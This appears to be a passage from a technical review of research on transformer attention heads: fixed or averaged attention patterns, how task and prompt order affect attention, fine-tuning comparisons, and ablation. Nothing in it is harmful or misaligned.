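$$z-\hat z = \sum_t (A_{st}-\hat A_{st})\,\bar v_t + \sum_t \hat A_{st}\,(\bar v_t-\mu_t),$$

where $A_{st}$ is the actual attention to type $t$ and $\bar v_t$ is the type's value vector in this text. The first sum comes from unusual attention weights and the second from unusual values. For repeated sequences in GPT-2, the attention part accounted for 0.37 of the deviation of 0.46. For tasks with examples in Gemma, the attention part was 0.29 and the value part 0.21, so a sizeable share of the deviation came from what the tokens contained.

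#### Which heads deviate most?

Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by averaging each head's actual and predicted outputs over many texts and comparing the two averages. Three induction heads were in the top 20. Previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads, which attend to copies of the current token, were near the bottom.

A previous-token head ranks this low even though the prediction ignores order, because across many texts its average output for a given token type depends on which tokens usually come before that type, and the averages capture this. In a single text, the prediction is poor. A low rank means that a head's average output is predictable from token types, whether the head works by position or by matching content. A high rank is equally ambiguous, because five of the top seven heads mainly copy information about absolute position.

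The timing during training is clearer evidence of a connection with induction. In Pythia-160m, the correlation between a head's deviation and its induction score was indistinguishable from zero up to step 256. It rose to 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 while induction heads were forming.

Deviations can also carry information about a task. The researchers took a head's average output at the end of prompts containing examples of a task and subtracted its mean-field output for the same final token. They added the differences for ten heads to a prompt with no examples and checked whether the model performed the task. With heads chosen by an existing causal test, Gemma-2-2B gave the correct opposite 82% of the time, compared with 57% using the heads' raw outputs. Choosing heads by the size of their deviation worked well for opposites, but accuracy on capital cities was 1%, compared with 91%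 using the causal test. The successful cases show that the differences can make the model perform a task. They concern the heads' outputs, so they don't establish that the attention patterns depend on the task.

### How much depends on the corpus?

Gemma 7B has an apostrophe head, which attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the opening marker. If 2% of tokens follow an apostrophe, the head's average attention to the previous token is about 0.02. In a corpus where apostrophes are twice as frequent, the average would be about 0.04, although the head follows the same rule. From the average alone, the head would also appear to attend weakly to the previous token, when it actually attends strongly to it in the rare cases where it is an apostrophe.

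Some averages carry over well from one corpus to another. Adler and colleagues got similar predictions of the average vectors on another web collection, Wikipedia text and books from before 1919, even when they estimated the averages on one corpus and tested them on another. Results on code can differ more. In Song and Zhong's measurements of Llama 2, the relative size of the positional part was 0.07 on Wikipedia text and 0.21 on GitHub code.

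### Why a stable average need not come from the architecture

An attention pattern can be the same for every input and still depend entirely on training. Aitken and colleagues showed this by training their networks to write the translated sequence in reverse order. The temporal components still determined the attention, but they now matched the first output with the last input. The architecture had not changed, so the change of task must have reversed the pattern. Low variance across inputs, which researchers also use to choose heads to replace with fixed patterns, is just as compatible with a learned cause as with an architectural one.

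Song and Zhong found a similar dependence on training data. When they trained a small transformer to add numbers, its positional vectors changed much less smoothly from one position to the next than those of language models. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the structure in the similarities between its positional vectors, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2. BLOOM's positional vectors stayed smooth even when the input was random tokens, which might suggest an architectural cause if considered without the addition result.

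## Replacing attention with fixed patterns

A head's attention pattern can vary a lot between texts without the variation being useful, and small variations can matter a great deal. To test this directly, researchers replace the pattern with a constant matrix $P$, so that the head's output at position $i$ becomes

$$y_i = \sum_j P_{ij} v_j .$$

The values $v_j$ still come from the text, so the head continues to pass information between tokens, but it can no longer attend to different positions for different texts. If the model then does as well as before on some measure, that variation contributed little to its performance on that measure.

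A drop in performance is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts all its weight on one token in half of all texts and on another token in the rest. Its average pattern splits the weight evenly between the two, which the head never does, and later layers may process the mixture poorly. Further training can let those layers adapt, so the result also depends on when the replacement happens.

### Translation models and pretrained encoders

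Early tests used translation models, whose encoders read the source sentence without a causal mask. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained models in which seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer had fixed attention patterns. Three attended only to the current, previous or next token. The other four spread their weight over the earlier text, the later text or the whole sentence. At the sixth token, for example, the head for earlier text gave the first four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64.

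This model had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 24.63 on English-to-German translation, compared with 25.02 for a model with eight learned heads. A model with one learned head and no fixed ones scored 23.87, so the fixed patterns were useful. They raised the score from 26.15 to 29.16 on Vietnamese-to-English translation, which had only 133,000 training sentences.

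In German-to-English translation, the remaining learned head mattered more when the decoder was shallower. Disabling that head at test time lowered BLEU by 0.78 points with a six-layer decoder and by 4.05 points with a one-layer decoder.

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, found that fixed bell-shaped patterns could rival learned self-attention in translation, while the decoder's attention to the source sentence mattered more. In *Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020), even random patterns were competitive on several tasks. These models had fixed patterns from the start of training, so the results show what a transformer can learn to work without, but not whether an ordinary trained model relies on varying its attention.

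In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) took the pretrained encoders BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and replaced each head's attention pattern with a constant, the head's average pattern over many texts. They left the models' own parameters unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Replacing every head lowered scores by 8% on average, but replacing half the heads usually made little difference. Models that did better with ordinary attention lost more when it was replaced.

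The scores for the smaller RoBERTa model show how much that average conceals:

| Task | Heads removed | Average patterns | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Finding names | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
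| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The first column matters because some tasks depend little on attention. For finding names, attention adds 0.35 to the score, and the average patterns recover 0.32 of that. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention adds 0.12, and the average patterns recover only 0.03. Most of attention's contribution to that second task therefore depends on the text, even though using the average patterns lowers the score by only about a tenth.

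Hassid and colleagues also gave every head the same generic pattern, with weights that decreased with distance. It did worse than the average patterns on all six tasks, scoring 0.77 for finding names. The useful patterns were therefore fixed across inputs but learned in training.

A constant matrix can assign attention only by position. About 40% of RoBERTa's heads put most of their weight on special marker tokens. The researchers moved the end marker to the same position in every input because a head that always attends to it would otherwise have seemed to vary. A head that follows a fixed rule about content, such as Gemma's apostrophe head, still fails the test because apostrophes appear at different positions in different inputs.

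### Random mixing and induction heads

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) replaced learned attention patterns with random ones. They draw the token-mixing weights of their model, MixiT, once before training and never change them. The weights in each row sum to one, but unlike softmax weights, some can be negative. The rest of the model trains as usual.

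They compared MixiT with an ordinary transformer and with a "Frozen-QK" model, which keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values but still computes queries and keys from the text.

| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
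| Finding the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chaining several induction steps | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |

In the addition task, matching digits are always the same distance apart, and a review's sentiment depends largely on which words it contains. Fixed mixing can therefore provide enough information for both tasks. In the last two tasks, the relevant token is in a different place in each prompt. Ordinary transformers find it with induction heads, but MixiT's fixed attention weights can't adjust to its position.

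Frozen-QK does form induction heads. Training changes the token vectors, and the random matrices turn them into queries and keys that match in the right places. MixiT therefore fails because its mixing doesn't depend on the input, not because it lacks trained query and key matrices. The same difference appears in language modelling, where the log perplexity on educational web text was 3.05 for the ordinary model, 3.16 for Frozen-QK and 4.08 for MixiT.

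Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT's performance to test whether a task requires in-context reasoning. A good score shows that a model can solve the task without input-dependent attention, though an ordinary transformer might still use it. A bad score is less conclusive. All three models memorised random pairs perfectly in one experiment, but in another that put more strain on their storage capacity, MixiT reached 67% and the ordinary model 100%. Memorising pairs doesn't require searching the prompt, so a lack of induction heads can't explain that gap.

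### Freezing heads halfway through training

Models can also start with ordinary attention and have it replaced with fixed patterns in some heads later. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did this to speed up training. Their main model had 124 million parameters and 144 heads, used RoPE, and was trained on 2.46 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

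Halfway through training, they ran the model on 32 texts and gave each head a variance score,

$$s = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert A^{(n)}-\bar A\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $T$ is their length, $A^{(n)}$ is the head's pattern on text $n$, and $\bar A$ is its average pattern. The double bars with the subscript $F$, when squared, mean the sum of all squared entries. The average is the constant matrix with the smallest expected squared error, and the variance score estimates that error. The researchers replaced the patterns of the lowest-scoring heads with their averages and resumed training. The value and output matrices of these heads continued to learn.

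#### A compact form for the pattern

An average pattern for 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million weights. Li, Tai and colleagues approximated it with one number $\alpha(j)$ for each key position and one number $\rho(i-j)$ for each distance:

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{\alpha(k)+\rho(i-k)}}, \qquad j\le i .$$

This needs only 8,192 numbers, plus the row totals. A large $\alpha(1)$ produces a sink on the first token, and a large $\rho(1)$ produces a previous-token pattern. If $\alpha(1)=3$, $\rho(1)=2$ and all the other numbers are zero, then at the fifth position the first token gets 66% of the weight, the previous token gets 24%, and each of the other three gets about 3%.

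Fitting these numbers requires only the total attention that the average pattern gives to each key position and to each distance. The best fit reproduces both sets of totals. The compact form can't represent some patterns, such as one in which the favoured distance changes halfway through the text. The researchers therefore used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much each fit differed from the average pattern, and rejected the fit if the divergence averaged more than 0.2 nats per row. In a separate test of all 144 heads, 118 passed. Using the compact form instead of the full averages changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

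### The cost during and after training

Over three seeds, replacing 25% of the heads at the midpoint raised the final perplexity by 0.77%, and replacing 50% raised it by 2.49%. In a larger model with about a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03% with one seed.

The timing made a large difference only near the end of training. With one seed and 25% of the heads replaced, the results were:

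| Training completed before replacement | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 40% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 60% | 0.71% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

Most of the gap between 0.66% and 8.17% comes from adaptation. On a small sample of text, perplexity was about 5% higher immediately after the midpoint replacement, and 2,500 further updates removed most of that increase. The model also came to rely more on the variation as it trained. Replacement immediately raised perplexity by 2.7% when made a quarter of the way through training and by 8.0% when made at the end.

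A model can thus learn to do without variation that a finished model relies on. The 8.17% figure is for the finished model, which uses changes in these heads' patterns to predict text, while the 0.66% figure reflects how well further training can compensate for losing those changes. Other heads can take over some of the work, and the value matrices and feed-forward networks can adjust to the fixed patterns. A small effect after further training is therefore weak evidence that the heads had fixed patterns to begin with.

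#### Random heads, removed heads and random patterns

Li, Tai and colleagues ran controls that support this reading. They used another set of runs with three seeds and its own baseline, and changed 25% of the heads at the midpoint:

| Change | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Give the lowest-variance heads their average patterns | 0.66% |
| Remove the same heads | 0.81% |
| Give randomly chosen heads their average patterns | 1.28% |

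Choosing heads at random, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the drop in performance, so the variance score does identify heads that are easier to replace. But replacing even random heads reduced performance fairly little once the model had adapted.

Removing the low-variance heads degraded performance by only 0.15 percentage points more than keeping them with fixed patterns. Fixing their patterns therefore did little harm in large part because these heads contributed little to the model's performance. Keeping the heads helped more when half the heads were changed, with degradation of 2.50% for fixed patterns and 3.03% for removal.

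The exact pattern also mattered little at 25%. In a single-seed comparison, random preferences for positions and distances, unrelated to what the heads had learned, raised perplexity by less than 0.8%, compared with 0.66% for the average patterns. Without these controls, the small increase from the average patterns could easily look like proof that they captured what the heads did.

### Why low variance favours diffuse heads

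The variance score depends on how widely a head spreads its attention. If one row of a head's attention pattern puts all its weight on one token in the first text and on another in the second, the squared differences from the row's average over the two texts add up to 1. If a diffuse head spreads the row's weight evenly over 500 tokens in the first text and over 500 different tokens in the second, each weight is so small that the squared differences add up to only 0.002. Both heads have changed their targets completely, but the diffuse head's score is 500 times lower.

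These two heads have the same KL divergence, with each text's weights diverging from the average by 0.69 nats. Li, Tai and colleagues also tried choosing heads by this measure, but replacing 25% of them at the midpoint then raised perplexity by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% when they used the variance score.

A possible reason is that the variance score is closer to the effect on the head's output. If the value vectors are uncorrelated, have an average of zero and have typical squared length $v^2$, changing the weights by $\Delta\alpha_j$ changes the output by an expected squared length of

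$$v^2\sum_j(\Delta\alpha_j)^2 .$$

A diffuse head averages many values, so its output changes little even when it attends to different tokens. A head can therefore have a low variance score even if its attention pattern depends on the text.

The heads the researchers selected fit this account. Their attention was more diffuse than that of other heads in the same layers, with 19% going to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others. Only 0.023% of the selected heads' attention went to the first token, so these were not typical sink heads. Most were in the first four layers.

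Diffuseness only partly explains the relationship between the variance score and the immediate performance drop from replacing a single head. Their rank correlation across the 118 heads with acceptable fits was 0.72, and it was still 0.54 after controlling for layer and diffuseness. The score also depends on the calibration texts, so a head active only on some domains can look constant if the sample leaves those domains out.

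### Rare abilities and average loss

A small increase in perplexity can come from a large loss on a rare task. An increase of 0.77% adds about 0.0077 nats to the average loss per token. If all of that fell on one token in a thousand, the loss on those tokens would rise by 7.7 nats, enough to lower the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 0.04%. The average would be the same if every token became slightly harder to predict.

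Average accuracy can hide such losses too. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models with about 500 million parameters that computed all their queries and keys from one stored text instead of the input, so their attention patterns were learned but the same for every input. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 50.0%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary attention. On LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test, accuracy fell from 22.9% to 1.4%.

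The seven-task average also makes the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing scores 39.9%. The fixed patterns kept 96% of the raw score but only 84% of the improvement over guessing. When Xue and colleagues used fixed patterns in every other layer and ordinary attention in the rest, LAMBADA accuracy recovered to 20.3%. The ordinary layers could apparently retrieve most of the information that the fixed ones could not.

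Losses were also uneven when Li, Tai and colleagues replaced heads in the trained language model Qwen3-4B without further training. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.4 percentage points with 10% of the heads replaced, 1.8 points with 20% and 4.8 points with 30%. At 30%, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but from 84.5% to 73.1% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Always giving the more common answer on BoolQ scores about 62%, so the model lost roughly half its advantage over that strategy.

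They also tested recall directly, using 124-million-parameter models that had trained for longer before the replacement. After further training on ordinary text, each model learned to retrieve values from a list of eight key-value pairs. On lists of 64 pairs, the models with 25% of their heads frozen averaged 54% accuracy over three seeds, compared with 26% for the ordinary models and 27% to 29% for models with heads removed.

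This result is compatible with MixiT's failure because three quarters of the heads could still match keys by content. But it doesn't show that the frozen heads did the retrieving. The advantage was much smaller in models with heads frozen at the midpoint (28% against 24%), and it did not appear in longer text that still contained eight pairs.

Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the recall task gave no consistent benefit either. On 32 pairs, the model with frozen heads was slightly ahead of the ordinary one at first, behind it after 50 and 200 further updates, and ahead again after 500. The large advantage on 64 pairs may therefore come from how a model learns the task with some heads already frozen, though the two experiments also used different calibration texts.

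## Changing the task given to a trained model

Freezing a head's attention pattern shows whether a model needs the pattern to vary, but not whether the variation depends on the text or the task. To find out, researchers can give one trained model two tasks and compare its attention, but changing the task usually changes the prompt too. Suppose a head attends to "sat" in "Translate into French: The cat sat down" and to the question mark in "What is 17 plus 25?" The two prompts share no words and differ in length and layout. A head that attends to past-tense verbs regardless of the task could behave the same way, because the second prompt has none.

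Using the same text for both tasks removes much of this problem. In a model with a causal mask, whether the instruction comes before or after the text determines which parts of the attention pattern can change.

### Placing the instruction after the text

Take a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, followed by an instruction, and let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$. Before the first layer, $h_i^{(0)}$ depends only on the token and perhaps its position. Now suppose that after layer $l-1$, the vector of every text token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Row $i$ of a head in layer $l$ uses one query, from token $i$, and the keys of tokens 1 to $i$, so

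$$\alpha^{(l)}_{ij} = f_j(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad j \le i \le n .$$

The head's output averages the values of the same tokens, and the feed-forward network processes each token separately, so $h_i^{(l)}$ also depends only on $x_1,\dots,x_i$. The same argument applies to the next layer. The first $n$ rows of the attention matrix are therefore identical for all instructions in every head of every layer.

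If a 20-token instruction follows a 200-token text, only the last 20 of the 220 rows in the attention pattern can depend on the task. Averaging over all 220 rows would make a real difference in those 20 look eleven times smaller.

The result also provides a check on an experiment. If the first $n$ rows differ by more than rounding error, something other than the later instruction has changed, such as a system message before the text. Models that adjust their RoPE frequencies to the length of the whole prompt are an exception. The check doesn't apply to encoders such as BERT, because they have no causal mask.

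*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) states the same fact in terms of information. Once the earlier tokens are known, their vectors add no information about later tokens.

The text's keys and values are fixed too. For a later token $i$, the ratio of its weights on two text tokens is

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = e^{\,a_{ij}-a_{ik}},$$

and with instructions of equal length, only the query $q_i$ can change this ratio. The individual weights also depend on how much attention the instruction itself receives. If the instruction's tokens get 20% of the attention for one task and 60% for another, every weight on the text halves, even if the head's preferences within the text stay the same. Dividing each weight by the text's total removes this effect. It also helps to end both instructions with the same token, so that the final query starts from the same word.

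### Placing the instruction before the text

When the instruction comes first, the attention row of every text token can change. Researchers need this order to test whether the task affects how a model processes the text, but it also introduces more accidental differences. A longer instruction adds keys to every softmax and shifts the text to later positions. If the instruction contains the word "colour", a head that matches repeated words can attend to it when "colour" appears in the text.

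The instructions should therefore have the same number of tokens, and the experiment should include several wordings of each task. Let $A_{s,p}$ be a head's pattern on the text when wording $p$ of task $s$ comes first, and let $d$ be a distance between patterns. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[d(A_{s,p},A_{t,r})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d(A_{s,p},A_{s,p'})\big], \qquad s\neq t,\; p \neq p',$$

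the average distance between tasks minus the average distance between paraphrases of one task. If the patterns for translation and summarising are 0.10 apart, and those for two translation requests are 0.09 apart, nearly all of the difference comes from wording. The paraphrases also have to avoid a common keyword. If every translation request contains "French", $\Delta$ may only measure the head's response to that word.

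When the instruction comes last, the same considerations apply to the rows after the text, because instructions for different tasks always differ in some words.

The order of a prompt's parts can matter a great deal even when the words and the task stay the same. Ok and Lee gave multiple-choice reading questions to 21 language models with causal masks. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.5% when it came after them. When the passage comes last, the causal mask keeps its information out of the options' vectors. Replacing those vectors in the middle and late layers with the ones from the passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points.

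Ok and Lee also kept the better order but prevented the options from attending to the passage. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, below the 54.5% for the worse order, so blocking this attention must have disrupted something besides the information that the worse order removes.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a similar change of route in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. When the question came after the image, preventing the answer position from attending to the question in all layers lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came first, this had no effect, but blocking attention to the image instead lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. If one task's prompt puts the question first and another's puts it last, a difference between the tasks in attention to the question may come entirely from the order.

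### Comparisons in which the text also changes

Much of the evidence on trained models comes from looser comparisons. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reported the head in Llama 2-7B that has varied patterns on code and a sink on Wikipedia text. They call a head *active* on a token when it contributes substantially to the residual stream, and *dormant* when it contributes little. To check that the head's pattern reflected its contribution, they set its output to zero. The model's loss rose considerably on code from GitHub and hardly at all on Wikipedia.

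This shows that the head matters more for one domain than for the other, but only the text varied. Content alone could produce such a switch, as it did in a small model that Guo and colleagues trained. In the training data, each character usually depended on the one before it, but after a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The model's single head attended to the preceding character at these triggers and to the opening marker elsewhere, so it switched many times within one text without any new instruction.

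An instruction placed after a code file could not change the Llama head's rows within the file. Testing whether those rows depend on the task would require placing different instructions before the same file, such as requests to find bugs or translate the comments.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, instead kept the task and changed some of the content, replacing the numbers in worked mathematics examples with Greek letters. PaLM-62B, a Google language model, solved 25.7% of the problems, down from 27.4% with the original numbers, and its average attention per token was nearly identical. The attention comparison they illustrate uses one randomly chosen question, and averages can hide changes in individual heads.

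#### Two tasks that share most of their heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the names task, the model should continue "Anna and Paul went to the shop. Paul gave a ring to" with "Anna". In the colours task, it reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of one of them.

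They replaced a head's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. After finding the heads that affected the answer directly, they worked backwards to the heads that influenced those. Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 were important for both tasks. Two sets of this size chosen at random from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads on average.

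In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later *mover heads* attend to a candidate answer and copy it. In the names task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colours task, three other heads guide the mover heads by gathering information about which object the question concerns. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing randomly among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no such effect.

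The two sets of prompts differed in wording, layout and task. The overlap is still informative, because differences in wording and layout would be more likely to reduce it than create it. The seven heads that mattered for only one task are weaker evidence of task-dependence, since the differences in wording or layout could also explain them.

Within the colours task, the researchers used prompts that differed only in which object the question named. The question comes after the list, so the causal mask guarantees that attention within the list is identical across these prompts. This applies the exact control to different questions within one task.

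### The same task in different prompts

Another approach is to keep the task the same and change how the prompt conveys it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) did this for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Some prompts gave examples, such as "Japan" with "Tokyo", and others gave a written instruction.

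They averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. They inserted that average while the model processed a prompt without useful task information, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Among the 20 heads with the largest effects for each kind of prompt, seven were the same in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the two Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

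Their uninformative instructions are a good model for other experiments. They used random token sequences, ordinary text and instructions for other tasks, matched to the real instructions in length and approximately in probability under the model. For the examples, they shuffled the answers instead. Shuffled answers still show the answer format, so this difference in baselines may explain some of the difference between the two lists of heads.

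The partial overlap means that a head's importance can depend on a prompt's wording and format even when the task stays the same. A researcher who presented one task with examples and another with instructions could easily mistake this effect for task-dependence.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap using a different criterion. They converted each head's output into the vocabulary words it most strongly favours and looked for words describing the task. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the heads they found this way in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions.

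The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest measured effects across tasks. Yang and colleagues made a separate list for each task with a fairly loose test, which a head passed if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

One of these heads produces words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. It produces "cities" both after the instruction "The capital city of Japan is", which contains "city", and after a list of countries and capitals in which the word doesn't occur, so it doesn't seem to be simply repeating the topic. To test whether the heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues inserted their average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Averages from examples and from differently worded instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts,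 while averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not. This is good evidence that the heads' outputs depend on the task, but it doesn't establish that their attention patterns do.

#### How stable are role labels?

Before attributing a change of role to a new task, researchers need to know how often roles change without one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for five Pythia models. In its task, which uses random words, the model reads a sequence of five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. It then has to produce the target.

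They labelled each head as a previous-token, sink, induction or diffuse head, based on its average attention at the final position. They then drew new words and labelled the heads again. Between 13% and 23% of heads changed labels, although the task, length and layout stayed the same. If a fifth of heads change labels between two tasks, the different words alone could be responsible.

Labels also depend on arbitrary cutoffs. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. A head with 0.31 of its attention on the first token counts as a sink at the standard threshold of 0.30, and a drop to 0.29 can remove the label. Comparing the underlying scores is safer than comparing the labels.

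The connections that an automated search identifies as important can be even less stable. In Pythia-1.4b, two searches using different words of similar frequency shared 38.5% of the connections that either selected, and searches using words of different frequencies shared 36.6%. Yet connections selected for only one frequency group helped almost as much with words from the others. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In those models, the method found differences in both the connections and what they did.

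### Attention before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a particular task. Researchers can then give the original and fine-tuned models the same input, which rules out the prompt as the source of any difference in attention. The difference can still come from further training in general, so a careful comparison also needs a copy of the model fine-tuned on something else and a second training run on the same task.

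In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of this kind using GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. According to a summary on TOPBOTS, they turned each head's attention matrix into a list of weights and computed the cosine similarity between the lists before and after three passes through the training data. Most weights changed little, and for most tasks the last two layers changed most.

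Cosine similarity can hide changes in heads with a sink. If a row's weights change from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.9, 0 and 0.1, the cosine similarity between the old and new rows is 0.99, although all the attention outside the sink has moved to a different token.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used KL divergence instead. For $T$ tokens, a head's change is

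$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^{\text{before}}\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}^{\text{before}}}{\alpha_{ij}^{\text{after}}},$$

averaged over test texts. They fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The layer averages were roughly 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B, but between 0 and 1 for Llama-2-7B.

A KL divergence of 7 is very large. For example, a token that had all of a row's weight before fine-tuning would have about 0.1% afterwards. But the divergence also becomes large when a token with moderate weight drops almost to zero. A fall from 0.5 to one millionth contributes 6.6 by itself. Li, Sen and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes, but these two models also come from different generations, so size may not be the reason.

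They then estimated which connections mattered for each fine-tuned model's answers. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important. Fine-tuning can evidently change attention without much effect on the answers, and it can leave an already useful head almost unchanged. Layer averages are coarse, though, because one important head can change a lot in a layer whose average changes little.

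The important heads differed by task. Li, Sen and colleagues report an overlap between important heads and induction heads in GPT-2 small, which implies that 19 of the 24 induction heads were important for CoQA, a question-answering dataset. About 18 would be expected by chance, because 109 of the model's 144 heads counted as important for CoQA. Only two of the 24 were important for SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Each task used its own texts, so this difference again combines the effects of task and content.

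*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a model trained to judge how relevant a document is to a search query. The training method keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. Attention between document and query increased in layers 8 to 22, while attention to words that occur in both generally fell from layer 11 on, except in the final layer. The model seems to have shifted towards comparing the two texts by something other than exact word matches.

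*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B attended more to users' stated preferences after fine-tuning on conversations that contained such statements. The evidence is four examples of attention from the model's response tokens. If each version of the model wrote its own response, the queries came from different words, which reintroduces the original confound.

The test text also affects how large the change appears. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their later layers differed on instructions. The paper measured activations rather than attention patterns, but each layer's attention depends on those activations. Testing a fine-tuned model only on ordinary text could therefore miss the relevant change.

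### When the pattern stays the same but the effect changes

A head's output can change even if its attention weights stay the same. Fine-tuning can alter the head's value and output matrices, and an instruction before the text can alter the token vectors they act on. If the instruction comes after the text, the text's vectors are the same for every task. When a later token attends to the text with the same weights in two tasks, the head therefore adds the same contribution from the text, and any difference in that contribution's effect must arise in later parts of the model.

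In the colours task, the three inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are active but not useful. They attend strongly to colour words, which would be reasonable targets, but spread their attention over the right and wrong answers alike. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt slightly improved the model's preference for the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted these heads and one other to act as they do in the names task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

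Kovaleva and colleagues likewise found that heads with the same kinds of attention patterns had different effects on different tasks, and that disabling some heads improved a fine-tuned BERT's performance. One could not tell which heads help by looking at attention alone.

*Ablation* tests this by removing a head's contribution. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages over many prompts. For the names task, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

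| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five heads attending to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads in the same layers | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Five heads attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads in the same layers | −4.4 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

Each figure for random heads is an average over ten draws. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the correct name did not reduce performance, even though their attention pattern suggests that they produce the answer. The 7-point gain from removing them is not clearly different from the effect of removing random heads, which varied by about 4 points from draw to draw.

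Previous-token heads best illustrate the difference between a head's attention pattern and its effect. Their attention should be much the same in every task. Yet on three tasks other than the names task, including continuing a sequence and remembering which person lives in which city, removing them from OLMoE did more damage than removing any other group Xu tested. On the names task, removing the same kind of head raised accuracy by 26 points. OLMoE already ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts, so almost all of the gain must come from ranking the correct name above words that aren't names.

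Showing that a head's attention depends on the task requires comparing its patterns on the same text under different tasks, with paraphrases of each instruction as a baseline. A large effect from ablation isn't evidence of this dependence. Once the comparison has found a difference, ablation can show whether it matters, provided that removing random heads from the same layers does less damage.

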